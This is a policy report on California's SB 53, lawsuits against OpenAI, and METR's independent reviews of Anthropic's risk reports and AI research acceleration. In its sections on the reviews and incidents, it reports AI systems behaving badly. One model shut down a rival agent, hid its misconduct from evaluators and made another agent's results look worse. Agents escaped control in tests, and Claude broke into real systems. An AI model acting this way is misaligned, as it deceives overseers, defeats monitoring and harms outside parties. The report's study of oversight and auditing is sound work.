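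The legal count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. If Kaplan counted the same way, most of the year's Claude models were outside the law's main requirements. In that case, Anthropic did not have to publish release reports for them or notify the state of critical safety incidents involving them, though the law encourages voluntary reports. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also refers only to frontier models.

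Anthropic is probably still a large frontier developer, because it needs to have trained, or started training, only one model above the threshold. If so, it would have to keep publishing a safety framework, but only for its frontier models. The law's whistleblower protection covers warnings about catastrophic risk from any of the company's general-purpose models, not only its frontier models, and applies to staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents.

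Anthropic published system cards for its main 2026 releases, with far more detail than California's SB 53 requires. For models below the law's training compute threshold, Anthropic could publish a card six weeks late, as xAI did, without breaking the law. Outsiders usually can't tell which models the law covers, because system cards tend to leave out training compute.

Lawmakers have good reason to use computing power to decide which models a law covers, because a developer can estimate it before training begins and so knows in advance which rules will apply. But as training methods improve, companies need less computing power to reach the same level of ability. If efficiency tripled every year, a model that took 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train this year would take 5 × 10^25 next year. It would then fall below California's threshold, even though it would be just as dangerous.

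The EU's threshold of 10^25 would still cover that model, and the Commission can also designate models on other grounds, such as their number of users. But with efficiency tripling every year, a threshold ten times lower would only delay the problem by about two years.

The experts whose 2025 report shaped SB 53 had warned against relying on size alone. They wanted lawmakers also to consider risk evaluations and a model's effects after release, according to *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025). A threshold based on evaluations would be a better measure of danger, but a developer might have to finish testing a model before it knew whether the law applied. California could avoid this by requiring a report for every general-purpose model that a large frontier developer releases. Some of those models would be harmless, but a short report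 on each would take little work.

California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027, but it can't make the changes itself. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that earlier drafts would have let the attorney general update the definitions by regulation.

### Complaints and lawsuits in 2026

In February, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made the first public allegation under SB 53. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity. The group said that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against deception and sabotage for such a model, and that OpenAI had not put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

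OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do so. It acknowledged that its framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for this kind of independence. Under SB 53, a company can defend a misleading statement as reasonable and made in good faith, but the law has no such defence for failing to follow a framework. The case would therefore depend on what OpenAI's own framework required.

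The group's September allegation concerns OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, in which the company promised to place each new model in a risk tier for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation, and for loss of control. The EU Code requires companies to assess the same four risks. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law. It described its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the Frontier Governance Framework as an explanation of how its practices meet legal requirements.

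That answer works better for some risks than for others. OpenAI did publish results on cyber and biological risks under the Preparedness Framework, so a reader loses little if the tier is missing. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework has no assessment of loss of control, which SB 53 lists among the catastrophic risks. If OpenAI assigned a tier for that risk, it should have published a summary of the result, and if it didn't assign one, it seems to have broken its own framework. Harmful manipulation is less clear because it isn't on the law's list.

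Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. In February, the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. Neither allegation appears to have led to a public case under the law.

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, but under older laws. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* lists two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models and that its careless testing put others at risk. The complaint cites OpenAI's count of more than 80 occasions when agents escaped its control in tests. Those were not 80 confirmed attacks on other organisations.

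OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that the company also denied withholding information and said it had briefed the attorney general's office several times. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

The older laws fit this case better than SB 53, which provides only for fines. Under the older laws, the state is asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It is also seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, far less than SB 53's maximum of $1 million. The suit could also reveal more than SB 53's reports have. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the exchange of evidence before a trial could produce a fuller account of what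 happened.

### Federal moves against state laws

On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that hinder a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) notes that New York's governor signed the RAISE Act soon afterwards. The order does not repeal any state law. The administration would need a court ruling, a valid federal regulation or an act of Congress to do that.

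The federal government had already tried to block state AI laws. A proposed ten-year ban on them failed in July 2025. That September, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) suggested that it might use its own authority to override them. *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) reports that California's attorney general joined 23 others in objecting. The federal government has since relied on voluntary promises, including an accord that Trump and six companies signed in September 2026.

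SB 53 lets California accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. Congress could still pass a weaker law that overrides SB 53.

### What the laws leave out

SB 53 doesn't require a company to publish how many accounts it bans, how often it reverses a ban, or how many users it refers to the police. The Tumbler Ridge shooting had eight victims, far below the law's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. The law also doesn't require OpenAI to publish its estimates of distress among ChatGPT users, or Anthropic to publish its Economic Index.

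European law covers more of these topics but doesn't always require publication. The Digital Services Act requires reports on content moderation. The AI Act requires providers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption, but they only have to give that document to the AI Office on request, not publish it. The Act's definition of systemic risk also includes serious effects on public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole, so a company may have to assess some harms that SB 53 doesn't cover. Neither European law requires companies to publish regular figures on bias or data labellers' pay.

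In September 2026, Newsom signed a separate law on companion chatbots, known as Adam's Law. Companies that let children use these chatbots must assess and document the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed product. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* also describes required default settings, including a limit of two hours' use a day. Adam's Law is closer to a formal impact assessment than anything in SB 53, because it starts with a particular group of people and kind of product.

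### Public reports, confidential reports or no mandate

California's legislature justified SB 53 partly by saying that voluntary reports were not consistent or sufficient. The delayed system cards of 2025 support that view. Publication also lets outsiders help with enforcement. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's framework with its system cards because both were public. If OpenAI had filed these documents confidentially, a state employee would have had to notice the missing tiers.

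Confidential reports let a company describe an unfixed security flaw to a regulator without also telling attackers about it. The legislature gave this reason for keeping incident notices and internal-use summaries from the public, and it limited access within the government to staff who need the information. This approach depends on a regulator with the time and expertise to use the reports. At the start of 2026, the Office of Emergency Services had not yet opened its official reporting system and was directing companies to a temporary contact, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

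The two approaches can work together. When a company redacts a published document under SB 53, it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An investigator could later use that version to check whether a redaction protected the public or only the company.

Opponents of SB 53 mostly objected to states setting the rules. Meta, Alphabet, OpenAI and the trade group TechNet lobbied against it and preferred uniform federal rules, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz saw some merit in the law but worried that it would encourage other states to legislate. Anthropic supported the law, though it too wanted federal standards. Fifty sets of state reporting rules would be a burden, but New York has so far reduced that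 risk by copying much of California's text. OpenAI has since backed the New York and Illinois laws.

Newsom raised another objection in 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill. He warned that by focusing on only the most advanced models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*). SB 53 has the same weakness if its threshold misses models as capable as recent versions of Claude.

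Making companies follow their own frameworks may also encourage them to promise less. Both of the Midas Project's complaints concern specific commitments OpenAI chose to make. A company with a vaguer framework would have been harder to accuse, and SB 53 lets companies weaken their frameworks if they publish the change and a justification. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that the law sets a very low floor. In November, Newsom's panel proposed raising it by having the state set baseline standards for every company, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). A company could then no longer reduce its legal risk simply by writing a weaker policy. Starting 7 December, legislators can introduce bills based on the panel's recommendations.

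## Outside review of a company's risk claims: METR and Anthropic

California requires a large developer to publish a summary of what outside evaluators did, but doesn't require it to give any evaluators access. Companies decide that themselves, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out. Anthropic has given METR access several times. METR began as ARC Evals, part of the Alignment Research Center, which tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself. METR's website lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. In the two most recent, METR agreed that the risk was low but found the company's argument for this weaker than it looked.

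### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic published its 186-page risk report on 14 August 2026. The report covers the company's models as of 15 July and addresses three dangers: misalignment in high-stakes settings, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. According to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, the models were Mythos 5 and Model 2, an unreleased model that Anthropic used internally.

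No experiment can show that a model will never cause a catastrophe, so Anthropic argues from several partial claims. In its February report, it first considered what to expect of a model before testing it, given its experience with earlier models, the incentives that training creates, and how hard researchers find it to produce a coherently or subtly misaligned model on purpose. Second, it tested the models and found misbehaviour limited to certain contexts, but no dangerous and coherent misaligned goals. Anthropic set out the threat more formally in August.

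In an argument of this kind, risk can be low because the model has no harmful goals, because it couldn't carry them out, or because safeguards would stop it. These reasons don't last equally well. The next release may be able to cause a catastrophe even if the current model can't, while good monitoring might still work on a somewhat stronger model.

Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" in February to "low" in August, though it thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". ITmedia describes some of the behaviour behind the change. In one experiment, several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources and good evaluations, and Mythos 5 shut down a rival. It also hid its own bad conduct from evaluators and made another agent's results look worse. This is evidence against the claim that the model has nothing harmful to hide, but these were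 controlled tests designed to bring out bad behaviour, so they don't show how often it happens in ordinary work.

The report also discloses Anthropic's own lapses, and thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several of them. Anthropic had graded models' chains of thought, the written reasoning that comes before an answer, during training. This may teach a model to write reasoning that looks acceptable, which makes the text less useful for spotting bad intentions. The company had also trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and had run agents with access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions. Few companies would invent such admissions, but each one weakens a particular part of the argument. The unmonitored agents, for example, weaken the claim that monitoring would catch misbehaviour.

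### The October review of the misalignment claims

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published by METR on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They could check whether the argument was coherent and whether the public version fairly represented the internal one, but could not check the internal report against the underlying records.

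METR's best guess was that, as Anthropic claimed, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and put less weight on safeguards and alignment training, so its agreement is much less reassuring for later models. By the time the review appeared, Anthropic had released two newer generations of Claude.

Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk if there were one. A clean test result is weaker evidence of safety when the test is less likely to find a problem. As a made-up example, suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault, and the tests never raise false alarms. A clean result lowers that chance to about 0.6% if the tests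 would find such a fault 95% of the time, but only to about 5% if they would find it half the time. So METR could accept the rating and still think the evidence for it was poor.

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report couldn't have reached that conclusion, and they still can't judge how bad the examples were. METR had some earlier evidence of weaknesses. In March, one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI, published two days after the October review, also found a number of vulnerabilities.

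Preparing for outside review can also expose mistakes. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. The tests had mistakenly given the model internet access. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic staff found a set that the search had missed and that the company had wrongly assumed was irrelevant. It contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Anthropic found nothing else as serious.

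### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

The October reviewers relied on the models' limited capabilities, so it matters a great deal how fast those capabilities are growing. METR studied that question in much more depth. Four of its researchers, together equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

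METR had far more information than the October reviewers. According to METR's summary, which thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the data included test scores for unreleased models, computing power used in training, measures of algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. Anthropic refused a few requests for information that it considered too sensitive.

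The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. METR found that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main measurement | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
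| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |
| Staff members' own estimates of their productivity | About 12 times |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the Haiku card's because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, Models 2 to 4, which finished training between July and October. Someone who could see only public models would have had much weaker evidence that progress had sped up at all.

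The lower figure with all developers' models is harder to explain. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations, that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also warned that the index may overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, according to METR, which would make any later period look fast.

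The staff estimates came from informal Slack polls, and METR treated them as very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and one researcher's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR had been just as sceptical of a survey that supported a reassuring conclusion. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February report for relying on a survey of model use with a small sample and coarse questions, and concluded that the report didn't adequately support its judgement on automated research.

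METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed a majority of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, mostly as an assistant to human researchers. That share is much less certain than the 1.9 figure. METR had no similar company without AI to compare Anthropic with, and it thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

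METR saw no sign that limits on computing power, data or new ideas would stop progress in the next 12 months. But it was not confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of those limits changed several times as it received more information. thezvi notes that the METR team had not predicted substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their fears biased their interpretation of the data.

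### Had Anthropic crossed its threshold?

Anthropic's safety framework sets its threshold for AI research at a doubling of the pace of progress, whether the company observes the doubling or expects it. In August the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not twice as fast, according to the investor site Webull. It judged that its models had not met the threshold, but with less confidence than in earlier reports. The models scored close to the maximum on its most concrete tests, so those tests could no longer register improvements.

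METR partly disagreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the November assessment. It accepted that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the early-warning threshold already. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". After reading her colleagues' assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought it looked as if Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

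METR's measurement can't settle whether AI has doubled Anthropic's pace of progress, because 2 is well inside its interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It also compares Anthropic's progress with the past, while Anthropic's statement in August compared it with what the company could do without AI. If progress is now 1.9 times the old rate and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old rate, so AI has made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. With the same 80% share, AI would have doubled the pace only if the total speed-up had reached about 2.7, near the top of METR's interval. The 1.6 is probably somewhat low, because AI was already helping a little before October 2025.

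Anthropic then said in the system card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, published on 9 November, that the threshold had not been met. The next day, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, it said it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

Both statements can be true. A system card covers the models the company is releasing, and Anthropic had not observed them doubling the pace of its research. The filing covers the whole company, including models that don't exist yet. Anthropic's published estimates had also been rising. It had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the September card for Opus 5.5 and 1.7 times in the Haiku card, before METR arrived at 1.9. Given that trend, a company would need little new evidence to expect a doubling soon.

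The order of the two documents is still awkward. Anthropic is unlikely to have formed its expectation overnight, and someone who read only the card would have thought the threshold had not yet been reached. A warning about future models matters at least as much to that reader as to an investor. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a 5 November statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, promised a report "in the coming weeks" on where the company stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic could have avoided the confusion by reporting observed and expected progress separately in the card.

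### Does METR's work amount to an audit?

For Brundage and colleagues, an audit requires an outside party with deep access to non-public information. They grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels. At higher levels, auditors see more and depend less on the company's word.

Level 1 is an audit of a particular system over a limited period, similar to the better outside testing that companies already allow. Level 2 gives auditors deeper access and covers more of the organisation. Level 3 checks more thoroughly what the company tells its auditors. At level 4, verification is continuous and would work even against a company that was trying to deceive its auditors. This level is intended to provide assurance for international treaties.

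The October review belongs at the bottom of this scale at best. Three people assessed a document that Anthropic had written, without the testing that even a level 1 audit would normally include. The review was closer to peer review of a scientific paper, which can catch faulty reasoning but usually misses bad data.

The November assessment fits somewhere between levels 1 and 2. METR spent 11 weeks inside the company, interviewed staff, analysed internal data and compared a published claim with private evidence. But it examined only one question, and Anthropic's staff collected much of the data and did some of the analysis. METR worked most closely with two of them. The assessment was far from able to withstand deliberate deception, though nothing suggests that Anthropic attempted any.

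Auditors also need standards to check claims against, and few exist for loss of control. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of auditing is ahead of the science. An accountant can check a company's revenue against shared rules, but AI companies don't make standardised claims about misalignment that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment benchmarks may only show that training taught the model to do well on benchmarks.

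If Cotra is right, publishing the evidence matters more than awarding a certificate. When reviewers apply an agreed rule, outsiders can trust the result without seeing every record. METR had to use its own judgement, so other experts need the evidence to decide whether they agree with its conclusions.

### Who pays, who redacts and who publishes

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, KSL reports. In August 2026, METR announced about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. Companies give it free use of their models, and Anthropic supplied tokens for the November work. Losing this free use would be inconvenient for METR, but losing access would be worse, because it could then no longer do this kind of assessment.

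| | October misalignment review | November assessment of AI research |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | The internal risk report | Most of the internal data it asked for, and about 15 interviews |
| What Anthropic could remove | Any part of the review | Any non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Control over publication | Anthropic could veto the review | METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on them |

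Anthropic didn't use its veto in October, even though the review was unflattering. METR made minor changes after hearing from the company and kept all its conclusions. An unused veto can still affect a review, since the reviewers know about it as they write. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future. Anthropic had already announced a new arrangement for independent evaluators, under which it plans to give six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers, according to Mother Jones.

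The redactions in November were much more damaging. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. The published version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, but it wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might well disagree. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic of rapid acceleration who thinks the public version "is missing too much".

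McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. This is a serious reason, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same one, and readers can't tell how much was removed for each purpose.

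Outside reviews can be published without heavy redaction. Earlier in 2026, METR assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. The assessment was about whether agents could escape their developers' control, which probably involved fewer trade secrets than an account of how a company trains models faster.

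Outsiders could check the redacted evidence without making it public. thezvi wants Congress to subpoena the full report. Less drastically, Anthropic could let a second group, with no role in the first assessment, read the full version in confidence and publish whether it agreed. Rival developers would learn nothing they could use, and the public would no longer depend on one organisation's judgement.

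A second opinion would also be useful because, according to Mother Jones, the people who work on catastrophic AI risk form a small world. The magazine mentions that Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors. The marriage is not evidence that METR's findings are biased, and Cotra described the November assessment as her colleagues' work, but financial auditing firms have rules for relationships of this kind. Mother Jones also contrasts METR with bank examiners, who don't need an invitation from the bank.

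### What the White House accord requires

At the federal government's request, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines implement a voluntary accord that the companies signed with President Trump in September.

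The dates and company names are specific, but they don't determine how good the audits will be. An auditor could examine whether a company follows its own procedures, whether its published claims about risk are true, or only whether it has a safety team. METR's two reviews show how much what an auditor can establish depends on access. In October METR could assess Anthropic's reasoning, while in November it could show that the company had understated a trend. A company could hire an auditor on either set of terms and meet the December deadline.

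The order of the deadlines is also a problem, because companies have to choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due and may sign contracts without knowing what the auditors will have to check. Standards for internal controls cover only part of what the public wants to know. They might, for instance, require a company to record who approved a release without limiting how dangerous the released model could be.

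A paid auditor has a conflict of interest because it wants the client to hire it again next year. METR avoids this by refusing payment. Accountants have long had the same conflict, but they work under professional rules, and regulators can punish them for a bad audit. Brundage and colleagues' levels could help even without a regulator. If each company published its auditor's scope, access and right to report unfavourable findings, readers could at least tell a level 1 audit from a deeper one.

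### Auditing bans and societal impact

METR's reviews of Anthropic concern catastrophic risk. They do not cover the company's count of 11.4 million banned accounts, its Economic Index, or OpenAI's estimates of distressed users. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online services to pay for a yearly independent audit, but Anthropic is too small for this requirement to apply.

These figures would be easier to audit than a claim about misalignment. An auditor could recount the bans from Anthropic's records, re-examine a random sample of them, and confirm how the company treats repeat accounts. For a usage study, the auditor could check how the company drew its sample and how well its model labelled private conversations. Existing methods would be enough for this work. The auditor would mostly need access to user data, which raises privacy problems METR didn't face with benchmark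 scores, and permission to publish an error rate the company might not like.
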